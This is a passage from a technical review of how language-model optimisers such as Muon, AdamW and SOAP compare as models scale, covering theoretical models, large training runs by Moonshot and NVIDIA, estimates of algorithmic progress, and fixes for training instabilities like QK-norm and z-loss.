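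Other transformer experiments are also consistent with a shared slope. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues, 2026) proposes an add-on to existing optimisers that holds each weight matrix at a fixed norm and learns the scales of its rows and columns separately. In mixture-of-experts models with 270 to 810 million active parameters, trained on 7.5 to 44 billion tokens, Muon with the add-on stayed ahead of ordinary Muon and AdamW over the whole range of compute, and reached AdamW's loss with roughly half as much. But compute varied by a factor of 18 at most, and over that range a 5 per cent difference in exponents would change the speedup by only about 16 per cent. The runs of Qiu and colleagues cover a factor of about 55, over which the same difference would raise a speedup of 1.4 to 1.7 or lower it to 1.15. Their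 steady 1.4 is therefore better evidence for equal slopes, provided that AdamW's transferred settings were as good as Muon's.

### A quadratic model of the loss

Theory could supply what the fits cannot, a reason for exponents to be equal or different. Volkova and colleagues start from the simplest case, a bowl-shaped quadratic loss with infinitely many directions. Gradient descent with curvature λᵢ in direction i (already multiplied by the step size) shrinks the distance to the minimum in that direction by a factor of 1 − λᵢ per step. A model of width d contains only the d steepest directions. If cᵢ is the initial excess loss in direction i, the loss after k steps is

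L = L* + Σ cᵢ (over i > d) + Σ cᵢ(1 − λᵢ)^(2k) (over i ≤ d)

L* is the irreducible loss. The first sum is the approximation error, from directions the model lacks, and the second is the optimisation error, from directions it has but has not finished learning.

The loss follows a power law when the curvatures do. If direction i has curvature λᵢ = 1/i² and contributes cᵢ = 1/i³ to the initial loss, learning it takes about i² steps, so 100 steps cover about ten directions and 10,000 steps about a hundred. The directions still unlearned after k steps contribute a loss of about 1/(2k), and those missing from a model of width d contribute about 1/(2d²). These two terms have the same form as the token and size terms of the usual scaling law. Once k passes d², the model has learned nearly everything it can represent, and the optimisation error falls exponentially rather than as a power law.

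The approximation error does not depend on how the model was trained, which agrees with the fitted size factors near 1. The token term is a problem for the shared law, because in the theory a better optimiser changes the slope. Accelerated gradient descent, which uses momentum that changes over time, raises the exponent of the optimisation error by one, from 1/k to 1/k² in this example. Volkova and colleagues reconcile this with their law by assuming that some transformation connects the theoretical loss to the measured one, and they choose its power for each optimiser so that the exponents match. The quadratic model explains why a loss might split into three parts, but gives no independent reason to expect a shared exponent.

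*Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (2025) proves a related result for a model with fixed random features. If the momentum constants depend on the size of the model, the loss falls with a better exponent than under plain stochastic gradient descent. In the paper's simulations, Adam had the same slope as stochastic gradient descent. An optimiser can improve the slope in such models, but fixed constants may not be enough.

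### Random features

*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) measures slopes directly in a small model of this kind. The student network computes N fixed random features of each input and learns only the weights that combine them into an output, to match a teacher network with 100 features. The inputs have 1,000 dimensions, and the variance of dimension i falls as i^−(1+s). A larger s puts more of the variance into a few directions, and Ramani and Jain take s ≈ 1 as typical of language.

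One study compared preconditioners, matrices that multiply the gradient to speed up progress in slow directions. Each iterative method ran for 2,000 steps, while the full inverse solved the problem directly. The researchers fitted the exponent α in L ∝ N^(−α) to models with 200 to 5,000 features, using ten random seeds.

| Method | α at s = 0.25 | α at s = 1 | α at s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.296 | 0.118 ± 0.066 | 0.014 |
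| Diagonal rescaling, standing in for AdamW | 0.302 | 0.163 ± 0.069 | 0.052 |
| Inverse square root of a matrix, standing in for Muon | 0.351 | 0.308 ± 0.026 | 0.221 |
| Full inverse | 0.351 | 0.314 ± 0.023 | 0.205 |

At the language-like setting, doubling the number of features cuts the loss by about 20 per cent with the full inverse and 8 per cent with gradient descent. As in the quadratic model, the gap arises because gradient descent learns the high-variance directions quickly but has not finished the others after 2,000 steps, so much of a larger model's extra capacity goes unused. Preconditioning evens out the learning speeds. When s is small, the speeds are already similar, so the choice of method matters much less.

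This result depends on the fixed number of steps. The problem has a single best solution, which the full inverse finds and gradient descent would also reach with enough steps, so the difference between their curves comes entirely from unfinished training. At s = 1 and 5,000 features, gradient descent ended 86 per cent above the best loss. If its excess at 200 features was negligible, this flattens its curve by ln 1.86/ln 25, or 0.19, about the whole difference between 0.314 and 0.118. Its points also fit a straight line less well on logarithmic axes (R² of 0.81, compared with 0.996 for the full inverse), so a single exponent describes them poorly. Ramani and Jain present their exponents as results for a limited budget, and real training has a limited budget too. But language-model experiments usually give larger models more tokens, whereas here every model size got the same number of steps.

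### From fixed features to transformers

A transformer trains all its layers, so its features change during training. Ramani and Jain think this could widen the gap between optimisers, if preconditioning helps a network find better features. It could also narrow the gap, if the network learns features that spread the variance more evenly and so reduce the need for preconditioning. The gain would then shrink as larger models got better at learning such features. They think this second effect, together with distortions at small sizes, most likely explains the fading speedups that Wen and colleagues found.

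The simple model also leaves out depth, attention and the cross-entropy loss. Its stand-in for Muon has no momentum and acts on a single layer of output weights, whereas Muon orthogonalises the updates of many matrices.

The size of the effect does not carry over either. Taken literally, a difference of 0.145 between the exponents of the stand-ins for Muon and AdamW would make the ratio of their reducible losses grow by about 38 per cent between 130 million and 1.2 billion parameters. In Wen and colleagues' runs at the Chinchilla ratio, Muon's lead shrank from 0.065 to 0.019 over that range. No transformer study described here found a lead growing at close to the predicted rate.

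In a different simple model, the optimiser does change the slope. Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*, trained a single softmax layer, like the output layer of a language model, to reproduce a fixed teacher's labels. They split its loss into one part from weights still too small to make confident predictions and another from weights pointing in the wrong direction. During a single run, both parts fell with exponents of about a third under stochastic gradient descent. Under Adam, the first part fell faster, with an exponent of 0.48, and the second hardly fell, with an exponent of 0.08.

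The optimiser changed the slope along a single run, but not when the researchers tuned the learning rate and batch size for each amount of data D. The best loss then fell as D^(−0.341) for both stochastic gradient descent and Adam. A higher learning rate shrinks the first part of the loss and enlarges the second, and the best rate balances them. This rate hardly changes with D for stochastic gradient descent, but falls as about D^(−0.25) for Adam. Six of the seven optimisers tested, including Muon, had exponents within 2.5 per cent of −1/3. Learning-rate schedules lowered the loss by 30 to 60 per cent without changing the slope, as long as the peak rate stayed within a fixed multiple of the best constant rate.

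Lee and colleagues varied the amount of data and kept the model's size fixed, so their result concerns only the token term. Their model is also a single layer trained without weight decay. Still, their result shows how poor tuning can look like a difference in slope. A researcher who kept Adam's learning rate constant while adding data would see Adam's curve flatten and might conclude that Adam scales worse. Qiu and colleagues saw a similar effect in transformers when they left the settings unscaled.

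Optimisers may produce structurally different models even where the loss has the same slope. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) compared how a measure of rank, roughly the number of directions that a trained model uses, grows with scale. In the tail of the frequency range, the growth exponent was at least 0.80 for Muon and at most 0.44 for AdamW at every learning rate that gave a reliable fit. A higher rank does not necessarily mean a lower loss.

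Ramani and Jain propose a direct test on transformers: training models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters with AdamW and Muon, on ordinary web text and on a version with a flatter spectrum, made for example by equalising the shares of different kinds of text. If their account is right, Muon should have a better exponent than AdamW on ordinary text and a smaller advantage on the flattened version. By the usual formula, the four largest of the 16 runs alone need about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, so their estimate of 4 × 10¹⁹ for all 16 is too low. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, the 16 runs would cost roughly $1,400 to $6,500. Giving each optimiser 20 configurations at each size and on each dataset, as Wen and colleagues did for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, would raise that to between $28,000 and $130,000.

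## Large training runs that test the small-scale results

Some developers have tested the extrapolations by training large models, usually in a few expensive runs. They take the settings from small models or from an older AdamW recipe, change the optimiser, and compare the new run with a single AdamW run on the same text.

Nobody sweeps the settings because of the cost of each run. The largest model in a study by NVIDIA, described below, took about 5 × 10²² operations to train. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, that run would cost about $60,000 to $280,000. A 20-run sweep like that of Wen and colleagues would cost $1.2 million to $5.6 million for each optimiser.

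A large run can show whether an optimiser stays stable for a hundred thousand steps and which of two optimisers reaches the lower final loss. If a new optimiser beats AdamW while using the settings that are truly best for AdamW, the result is conservative, because tuning the new optimiser further could only increase its lead. Seed noise matters little in models this large.

The size of the lead is much harder to measure. Under the rule with exponent 0.05, if AdamW's final loss is 1 per cent above the best it could reach, the other optimiser's speedup is overstated by about 20 per cent, and only a hyperparameter sweep would reveal the error. A comparison at one model size also can't show how the speedup changes with scale.

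### Moonshot's ladder of small models

*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) combines experiments on small models with one large training run at Moonshot AI. The five small models were dense, had 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and were trained on 22 to 26 tokens per parameter.

They tuned AdamW at several compute budgets. At each budget they tried different splits between parameters and tokens, then searched a grid of learning rates and batch sizes around the best split, and repeated the procedure two or three times. They did not search for Muon's best settings. They rescaled its updates to the size of AdamW's and reused AdamW's learning rate, weight decay and batch size. The fitted curves were

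AdamW: L = 2.608 × C^(−0.054)

Muon: L = 2.506 × C^(−0.052)

From these curves, Liu and colleagues concluded that Muon needs about 52 per cent of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss, a speedup of 1.9. At equal compute, the two optimisers' losses differ by only about 3.4 per cent. If better tuning lowered AdamW's losses by 1 per cent, the speedup would fall to 1.6, close to the top of the range that Yu and colleagues measured at similar sizes. Such an improvement is plausible because Moonshot used low learning rates for AdamW, which Wen and colleagues criticise.

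On these curves, Muon's lead shrinks slowly as compute grows. AdamW's exponent is slightly larger, so the share of AdamW's compute that Muon needs rises as C^0.038. Starting from 52 per cent, it would reach 57 per cent at ten times the compute and 68 per cent at a thousand times. The curves are unlikely to hold that far because they leave out the irreducible loss, and rounding in the two exponents alone could put the last figure anywhere between 59 and 78 per cent.

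The study also found that in long runs of the original Muon, which has no weight decay, some weights grow too large. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, about five times the compute-optimal amount. The loss fell faster at first with the original Muon than with AdamW, but Muon with weight decay ended with a lower loss than either. Speedruns are too short to reveal the problem with the weights, but a small model can reveal it if trained for long enough.

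### Moonlight and its AdamW twin

For the large run, Moonshot trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 15.3 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. Each token uses 2.24 billion of those parameters. A second model, Moonlight-A, used AdamW but otherwise had the same training settings. Liu and colleagues compared the two after 1.2 trillion tokens, and included a model of the same architecture that DeepSeek had trained with AdamW on 1.33 trillion tokens.

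| Test | DeepSeek's model, AdamW | Moonlight-A, AdamW | Moonlight, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 53.3 | 60.2 | 60.4 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 41.4 | 45.3 | 43.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 26.8 | 29.3 | 37.2 |
| MBPP (programming) | 36.8 | 49.2 | 52.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 31.4 | 43.8 | 45.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 10.7 | 16.1 | 19.8 |

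Moonlight beat Moonlight-A on 10 of the 11 tests that Liu and colleagues report, losing only on BBH. The gains were largest in programming and mathematics. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so its 7.9-point gap amounts to 13 problems and could be due in large part to chance. The 3.7-point gap on MATH, which has 5,000 problems, is more reliable.

Moonlight-A and DeepSeek's model, both trained with AdamW, differ more from each other than Moonlight differs from Moonlight-A. Moonlight-A scored 6.9 points higher than DeepSeek's model on MMLU and 12.4 points higher on MBPP, although their architectures are almost the same. The training text probably accounts for most of that difference. This is a reason to distrust Moonshot's other published comparison, between the finished Moonlight and models from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Moonlight did better than most models of its size, but it was trained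 on different data, including a last stage of 500 billion tokens of Moonshot's best text on mathematics, code and reasoning.

Another weakness is that Moonlight and Moonlight-A were compared too early in the learning-rate schedule for a reliable ranking. After 1.2 trillion tokens, the learning rate in Moonlight's published schedule was still about 89 per cent of its peak. The comparison also shows the gain only at equal compute, because Moonshot did not train Moonlight-A for longer to see how many tokens it would need to catch up. The claim of 52 per cent therefore rests on the ladder of smaller models, the largest of which has 1.5 billion parameters.

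Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned both checkpoints on example instructions and answers, using each optimiser in turn. The model that used Muon in both stages scored 68.0 on GSM8K, against 62.1 to 64.9 for the other three combinations. But when they fine-tuned a finished Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the Muon version scored 85.8 and the Adam version 89.8. A developer who changes the pretraining optimiser may therefore need to change the later stages as well, which comparisons of pretraining losses do not show.

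### Adoption by other developers

Several developers have since used Muon for far larger models. According to a post by NVIDIA, these include Moonshot's own Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, and Z.ai's GLM-5. DeepSeek uses Muon for most of the weights in DeepSeek-V4 and AdamW for the embedding, output and normalisation layers. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its developers chose Muon for "faster convergence and improved training stability", and they rescale its updates so that they can reuse their AdamW settings. *Motif 3* (2026) describes another model trained with Muon throughout.

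Adoption is good evidence that Muon works at this scale. A developer who uses an optimiser in a very expensive run has probably seen it do better in internal tests, since a failed run would cost more than the optimiser could save. Adoption is weaker evidence of how much compute Muon saves, because a developer could reasonably choose it for a gain of 10 per cent, for its tolerance of large batches, or because it stores one running average per weight instead of AdamW's two. DeepSeek and Motif both built on Moonshot's recipe, so their choices are not independent tests. Groups that tried Muon and went back to AdamW have little reason to publish. DeepSeek's comparison of V4 with its older V3.2 does not isolate the optimiser's effect, because the architecture also changed in many ways.

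Moonshot's success may also have depended on favourable conditions. *Dion3* (2026), which proposes a relative of Muon with less overhead, lists three. Older versions of the standard training software split the optimiser's data among processors in a way that happened to leave most matrices whole, but newer versions do not. Kimi consists almost entirely of small experts, so most of its matrices stay small even at a trillion parameters, which keeps Muon's overhead low. Moonshot's way of spreading the experts over many processors also spreads Muon's work, with little extra communication. Motif's developers relied on a similar arrangement for their experts.

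Muon adds little overhead when training mixtures of experts. In NVIDIA's training speed tests on its GB300 processors, Muon slowed the model's calculations by about 2 per cent for Kimi K2 and 4 per cent for a mixture of experts with 30 billion parameters. A dense model of the same total size has much larger matrices, so Muon's adoption in mixtures of experts is weak evidence of how it would perform in dense models.

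### NVIDIA's runs on trillions of tokens

Khona and colleagues, who also work at NVIDIA, published loss curves and test scores for both optimisers in two models that each took about three times as much compute as Moonlight's twins. One has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and trained on 3 trillion tokens. The other has 72 billion parameters, 8 billion active, and trained on 1 trillion. Both replace some of the transformer's attention layers with Mamba layers, which carry a running summary of the earlier text.

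The AdamW baselines used 25 million tokens per step, about 50 times the batch in a typical small experiment. The researchers transferred the learning rates to Muon by RMS matching and adjusted them for batch size by the square-root rule. The runs with larger batches started at 2 million tokens per step and doubled the batch at intervals.

With 25 million tokens per step, Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW on the 30-billion-parameter model and had fewer sudden jumps in loss. Muon also did well with 50 and 75 million tokens per step. Larger batches usually had higher loss than smaller ones early in training and lower loss later, especially in long runs, so a short test would have ranked them wrongly. On the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon with 50 million tokens per step ended with a lower loss than AdamW with 25 million. These are training losses, but Khona and colleagues report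 that training loss tracks validation loss on their data.

The test scores favour Muon less uniformly. Each column heading gives the optimiser and the number of tokens per step.

| Test | 30B: AdamW, 25M | 30B: Muon, 25M | 30B: Muon, 50M | 30B: Muon, 75M | 72B: AdamW, 25M | 72B: Muon, 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.38 | 73.71 | 74.80 | 74.00 | 74.59 | 74.89 |
| MMLU-Pro | 54.45 | 58.19 | 56.77 | 55.61 | 57.52 | 59.60 |
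| HumanEval | 63.26 | 62.56 | 64.79 | 62.22 | 57.62 | 65.79 |
| HumanEval+ | 58.63 | 59.63 | 62.13 | 59.18 | 56.40 | 61.86 |
| MBPP | 67.61 | 68.91 | 69.92 | 68.15 | 66.79 | 70.99 |
| MBPP+ | 59.36 | 57.80 | 57.94 | 58.02 | 55.07 | 55.26 |
| MATH-500 | 71.50 | 75.50 | 74.05 | 73.25 | 80.20 | 75.60 |
| GSM8K | 87.79 | 89.54 | 89.08 | 89.69 | 87.87 | 85.97 |
| RACE | 85.17 | 85.45 | 85.55 | 85.84 | 85.26 | 86.32 |
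| ARC Challenge | 88.40 | 88.05 | 89.50 | 89.16 | 89.09 | 89.16 |
| WinoGrande | 72.93 | 74.51 | 72.69 | 74.19 | 73.95 | 75.37 |
| HellaSwag | 81.06 | 81.51 | 81.39 | 81.23 | 82.33 | 82.37 |

At equal batch size on the 30-billion-parameter model, Muon scored higher than AdamW on nine tests and lower on HumanEval, MBPP+ and ARC Challenge. On the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon scored higher on ten tests and lower on both mathematics tests, by 4.6 points on one of them. The 72-billion comparison changed the optimiser, batch size and batch schedule together, so any of the three might explain AdamW's lead in mathematics.

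Many of these gaps are no larger than the effect of an unrelated change. When Khona and colleagues repeated the 72-billion Muon run in 8-bit arithmetic, its loss was slightly worse, but its score rose by 3.2 points on GSM8K and by 3.5 on MBPP+. AdamW's 1.9-point lead on GSM8K is smaller than that change, so it is weak evidence of a real difference. Its lead on MATH-500 is larger than the 1.5-point change from 8-bit arithmetic on that test, so that comparison is worth repeating.

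The evidence for very large batches is incomplete. Khona and colleagues conclude that Muon and SOAP keep their quality at up to 100 million tokens per step while AdamW degrades. But they ran AdamW only up to 50 million, so their comparison at 100 million is between Muon and SOAP alone. They also left AdamW's averaging constants and ε unchanged as the batch grew. The rule of Mlodozeniec and colleagues would have lowered β₁ from 0.9 to 0.8 for a doubled batch, so AdamW may have done worse than it would have with adjusted settings. The result does agree with the batch-size experiments of Yu and colleagues on small models.

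SOAP finished slightly ahead of Muon on a 30-billion-parameter transformer mixture of experts, after the researchers fixed an instability that had made SOAP diverge on a dense 8-billion-parameter model. They recommend SOAP over Muon where memory allows. They published only losses for this comparison, not test scores. Yu and colleagues found the same order at 1.56 billion parameters.

An early gain can fade over a long run. Many programs store the three matrices that produce attention's queries, keys and values as one block. Splitting the block before Muon orthogonalises it lowered the loss early in training, but by the end of a trillion tokens the loss was the same with or without the split.

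### Comparisons by an outside researcher

Moonshot and NVIDIA both had a stake in the optimisers they tested. In *AdamW or Muon?*, Lingle trained dense models with 1.2 billion parameters on 26 billion tokens of FineWeb, trying at least five learning rates for each optimiser. The best AdamW run reached a validation loss of 2.516 and the best Muon run 2.514. Lingle calls this margin nontrivial, but by the rule with exponent 0.05 it corresponds to a difference of less than 2 per cent in compute.

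In a second experiment, Lingle trained models with 4.7 billion parameters and gave both optimisers the same running time. AdamW took 50,000 steps, about 105 billion tokens. Muon's steps took about 16 per cent longer, so it completed 43,000. Muon still reached a lower loss, 2.237 against 2.243, and AdamW would need about 5 per cent more compute to match it. Counted in tokens, Muon's speedup is about 1.2, in the same range as the 1.1 to 1.2 that Wen and colleagues found at 1.2 billion parameters. Muon's longer steps cancelled most of that gain, whereas NVIDIA measured an overhead of 2 to 4 per cent on its own optimised software.

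Muon's lead was larger in the second experiment, which could be due to the larger model, the larger batch, or both. The batch grew eightfold, from 0.26 to 2.1 million tokens, and Muon's advantage tends to grow with batch size.

A later experiment by Lingle raises a doubt about the batch size used in the larger one. Lingle searched for the best batch size and learning rate for Muon on models with 46 to 368 million parameters, and compared the results with an earlier search for AdamW. The best batch size grew with the number of training tokens D as 34.95 × D^0.4 for Muon and 0.480 × D^0.6 for AdamW. For the 105 billion tokens of the larger experiment, the formulas give 0.9 million tokens per step for Muon and 2 million for AdamW. If they hold, the 2.1 million that Lingle used for both optimisers was close to the best batch size for AdamW but more than twice the best for Muon. This is a long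 extrapolation, though, because the longest runs used to fit the formulas had about one billion tokens.

The best learning rates also followed different trends for the two optimisers, but Moonshot's ladder and NVIDIA's runs reused AdamW's settings for Muon. Reuse would usually reduce Muon's lead, so these large runs may understate its advantage, while a poorly tuned AdamW baseline would overstate it. Telling which error is bigger would require sweeps at the large size.

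### Which past improvements a small model would have revealed

The large runs test one optimiser at a time. Researchers have also reviewed a decade of improvements in language models to see how many would have stood out in small experiments. They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the older method needs to reach the same performance.

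Ho and co-workers estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better methods made pretraining about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce that figure with small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They took a small transformer, undid one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a fixed loss. Changes to the activation function, position encoding, normalisation, learning rate schedule and optimiser each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, including the move to a transformer from an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7, so gains measured one at a time can overstate their combined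 effect.

Adding published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better tokenisers brings the total to about 76, far below 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether gains that grow with compute could explain the rest. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted a power law to each architecture.

| Point of comparison | Compute an LSTM needs, relative to a transformer |
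|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3, about 10¹⁵ operations | 7.9 times |
| Loss of 4.4 | 29 times |
| Budgets typical of 2017, extrapolated | 77 times |
| Budgets typical of 2023 (1.3 × 10²² operations), extrapolated | 352 times |

The transformer in the last row divides its compute between parameters and tokens by the rule of Kaplan and colleagues. Switching to the rule of Hoffmann and colleagues multiplies the gain by 3.7 at 2023 compute budgets, and the improvements that help equally at every size multiply it by another 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold. The gain in the last row and the gain from switching rules both grow with compute, and together they account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

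On this evidence, a small experiment would have shown the transformer winning, but with a gain about 45 times smaller than it eventually reached. The gain's growth was visible in the ladder, where it rose from 7.9 to 29 within sizes that a university can afford, but it would not have been visible at any single size.

Training a model with 29 million parameters at the Chinchilla ratio takes about 10¹⁷ operations, so the fitted lines are extrapolated over a factor of about 100,000 in compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two gains still make up most of the total if the difference between the exponents is 25 per cent larger or smaller. They also concede that LSTMs have had far less tuning at scale than transformers, and that better settings could narrow the gap. Ho and co-workers had earlier fitted historical models and judged the contribution of changes in the exponents negligible.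 However, budgets grew as methods improved over those years, so historical data can hardly separate a gain that grows with compute from one that grows with time.

Gundlach and colleagues found no such growth in Adam's advantage over stochastic gradient descent, or in the gains from the other changes to the transformer since 2017. This is only mild evidence that an optimiser's lead stays constant as models grow, because their models were very small and they could hardly train a transformer by stochastic gradient descent with a batch size above 128. They did not test a matrix-preconditioned optimiser.

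*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues, in reply to Gundlach and colleagues, that developers found methods that suit large runs because they were building ever larger runs. If compute stayed scarce, researchers might instead find methods that get more out of small runs. If this argument is right, the record of past discoveries reflects what people searched for and does not show that small experiments generally miss the best ideas.

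In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues sorted improvements into those that help at every scale and those that help mainly with more compute. To test this distinction, they trained GPT-2-style models with about 50 and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each, adding one technique at a time.

| Added technique | What it does | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
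|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Rescales each vector | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Marks positions by rotating vectors | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Computes the same attention faster | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The three above together | | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Shares part of the calculation among attention heads | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Lets each position see only some earlier ones | 0.52 | 0.96 |

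A researcher with only the smaller model would have rejected multi-query and sparse attention, which looked harmless at about twice the size. The gains that were supposed to be the same at every scale shrank by about half in combination, so the two groups are less distinct than they sound. The two model sizes are also too close together to establish a trend.

The reported losses and gains for the larger model are inconsistent. Its best validation loss was 3.542 without any added technique and 3.418 with sparse attention. Sanderson and colleagues define gain so that a model that reaches a lower loss in the same number of steps must have a gain above 1, but they report 0.96 for sparse attention. Multi-query attention has the same problem, with a loss of 3.535 and a gain of 0.93. If the losses are right, sparse attention clearly hurt performance at 50 million parameters but clearly improved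 it at 110 million.

Training loss also doesn't capture all of a technique's benefits. Multi-query attention saves memory when a model generates text, and in its original test it made generation about 12 times faster while leaving training speed unchanged. FlashAttention needs as many operations as ordinary attention, but it cut the training time of the larger model from 484 to 320 minutes. Sanderson and colleagues left mixtures of experts out of the experiments because such models are hard to build at such small sizes. From published results, they estimate that the design is worth a factor of 7 to 11. Gundlach and colleagues use a factor of 2, which they also did not measure in a small model.

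## Training failures that appear only in large models

Final losses can rank two optimisers only if both runs finish. Large runs often fail before then, sometimes with settings that worked in a smaller model. A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss, and many runs recover within a few steps. In a divergence, the loss rises and stays high, and the developer has to restart from a saved checkpoint. In both cases, values inside the network can start growing without limit long before the loss changes.

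Attention scores are the best-studied example. In each attention head, every position has a query vector q and a key vector k, and the score of a pair of positions is q·k/√d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. The softmax function turns a position's scores into weights that add up to 1, each proportional to e raised to the score. If one position's score is 10 above the others, it gets about 22,000 times the weight of any other. The head then copies almost entirely from that position, and its gradient almost vanishes, so further training can hardly correct it. Scores can grow quickly because q and k each come from their own weight matrix, so doubling both matrices quadruples every score.

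A small run may finish before these failures appear. At the Chinchilla ratio, a model with 130 million parameters trains for about 5,000 steps, while Moonshot's Kimi K2 trained for about 220,000. Small models also tolerate higher learning rates, so a rate that is safe for them may be too high for a larger model.

### Provoking failures with high learning rates

Small models can also fail in the same ways at higher learning rates, so researchers can study these failures with less compute. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reproduced two of them, runaway attention scores and drifting output scores, by raising the learning rate of small models. Other researchers had first reported the former in an image model with 22 billion parameters and the latter in PaLM, a Google language model from 2022.

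Wortsman and colleagues trained decoder-only transformers with AdamW for 100,000 steps at seven peak learning rates between 0.0003 and 0.3. They measured each model size's learning rate sensitivity, which is the gap between the final loss and the best loss, averaged over the seven rates. For failed runs, they used the loss before training as the final loss. That loss was about 10.4, so if the best loss is about 3, each failed run adds roughly 1 to the average. Learning rate sensitivity grew with model size.

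Without a remedy, attention scores began to grow uncontrollably at lower learning rates in larger models. Query-key normalisation (QK-norm) rescales the queries and keys to a standard size before multiplying them, so the scores no longer grow with the weight matrices. With QK-norm, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully at a peak learning rate of 0.3, 75 times the best rate that Wen and colleagues found for AdamW at 520 million parameters. Maximal update parameterisation kept the best learning rate steady across widths but did not remove the need for QK-norm at high learning rates.

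The other failure affects the output scores, which the softmax turns into token probabilities. The probability of token i is e^(yᵢ)/Z, where yᵢ is its score and Z is the sum of e^(y) over the vocabulary. Adding the same number to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so the loss does nothing to stop all the scores from drifting together. In a model with 2.4 million parameters and a learning rate of 0.1, they became very negative towards the end of training and the loss diverged. PaLM's developers had added a penalty called z-loss,

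0.0001 × (ln Z)²

If every score falls by 100, ln Z also falls by 100, and z-loss adds a penalty of 1 for a model that started with ln Z = 0. Z-loss prevented the failure in the small models as well. Weight decay also prevented it in the larger models that Wortsman and colleagues tried.

Large attention scores were an early sign of divergence. Every run whose largest score exceeded 10,000 after 2,000 steps went on to diverge. Wortsman and colleagues fitted a curve of the largest score against model size at each learning rate, and predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would diverge at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained that model, it did diverge, and its largest score was close to the predicted value. They also forced high scores on a model with 10 million parameters. Its loss worsened at scores of about 1,000, and at 10,000 the loss was worse than that of a model that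 sees only the current token.

AdamW's constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, can also weaken AdamW as a baseline in large models, even when it has no visible effect in small ones. Gradients shrink as models grow, and when a typical gradient is as small as ε, the denominator √v + ε is twice √v, which halves the update. At 4.8 billion parameters and a learning rate of 0.3, lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ reduced the loss. Khona and colleagues kept 10⁻⁸ for AdamW and SOAP in their much larger models and list this as a limitation of their study.

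### Rounding errors in long runs

Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, attribute the damage from drifting output scores to rounding. Without rounding, a drift shared by all scores would leave the probabilities unchanged. Most developers train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits, in which neighbouring values between 256 and 512 are 2 apart. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2.4 and 1.4, so that the first is 2.7 times as likely as the second. If all scores drift down by 300, these become −297.6 and −298.6, which both round to −298, and the two tokens become equally likely.

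The drift comes from Adam's rescaling. For each column of the output matrix, the gradients sum to zero over the vocabulary, so plain gradient descent leaves the average row unchanged. Adam divides each gradient by a running measure of its past size, which differs between common and rare tokens. The rescaled gradients no longer sum to zero, so the average row moves a little at every step.

Chen and colleagues trained models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens, 28 times the Chinchilla ratio, at a peak learning rate of 0.1. Runs that stored and computed the output layer in 16 bits failed first, and runs with the usual 32-bit weights and 16-bit arithmetic failed later. All five seeds stayed stable when the output layer used 32-bit arithmetic. With 16-bit arithmetic, either z-loss or training the output layer using stochastic gradient descent with momentum prevented the failure.

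By the usual formula, each of these runs takes about a fiftieth of the compute of a one-billion-parameter run, so provoking the failure takes little compute if the small model trains for long enough. But the researchers used an unusually high learning rate and turned off weight decay, which would have delayed the failure. They caution that the results may not fully transfer to the spikes seen in larger models.

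### How widely developers use the fixes

Both fixes, QK-norm and z-loss, are now common but not universal. Google used QK-norm in Gemma 3, and Alibaba used it in Qwen3. Chen and colleagues describe z-loss as a standard safeguard in many training recipes. According to *Selected Experiment Reports*, the open research lab Marin made z-loss a default because it seemed harmless, and it also reduced exploding output scores late in training. Mukherjee notes in *qk norm* that Arcee's AFM-4.5B does not use QK-norm, perhaps because the model is too shallow to need it.

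Marin had to add QK-norm to its 32-billion-parameter model partway through training. It had reused the AdamW schedule that worked at 8 billion parameters, and most of the recipe transferred. But Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that persistent loss spikes appeared at around 70,000 steps. Clipping the updates, skipping outlying batches and switching to Muon did not solve the problem. The instability ended when Marin moved the run to Qwen3's architecture, which includes QK-norm. The 8-billion-parameter model, a quarter of the size, had not shown these spikes.

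Remedies that do not act on the attention scores can fail even when applied early. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) reports that, in runs whose low-precision attention was collapsing, shrinking the query and key weights restored healthy training with both random seeds, at final losses of 3.67 and 3.70. Cutting the learning rate tenfold at the same step still gave a final loss of 6.65. Runs restarted from two earlier checkpoints, with the data reshuffled and the optimiser reset, both collapsed again.

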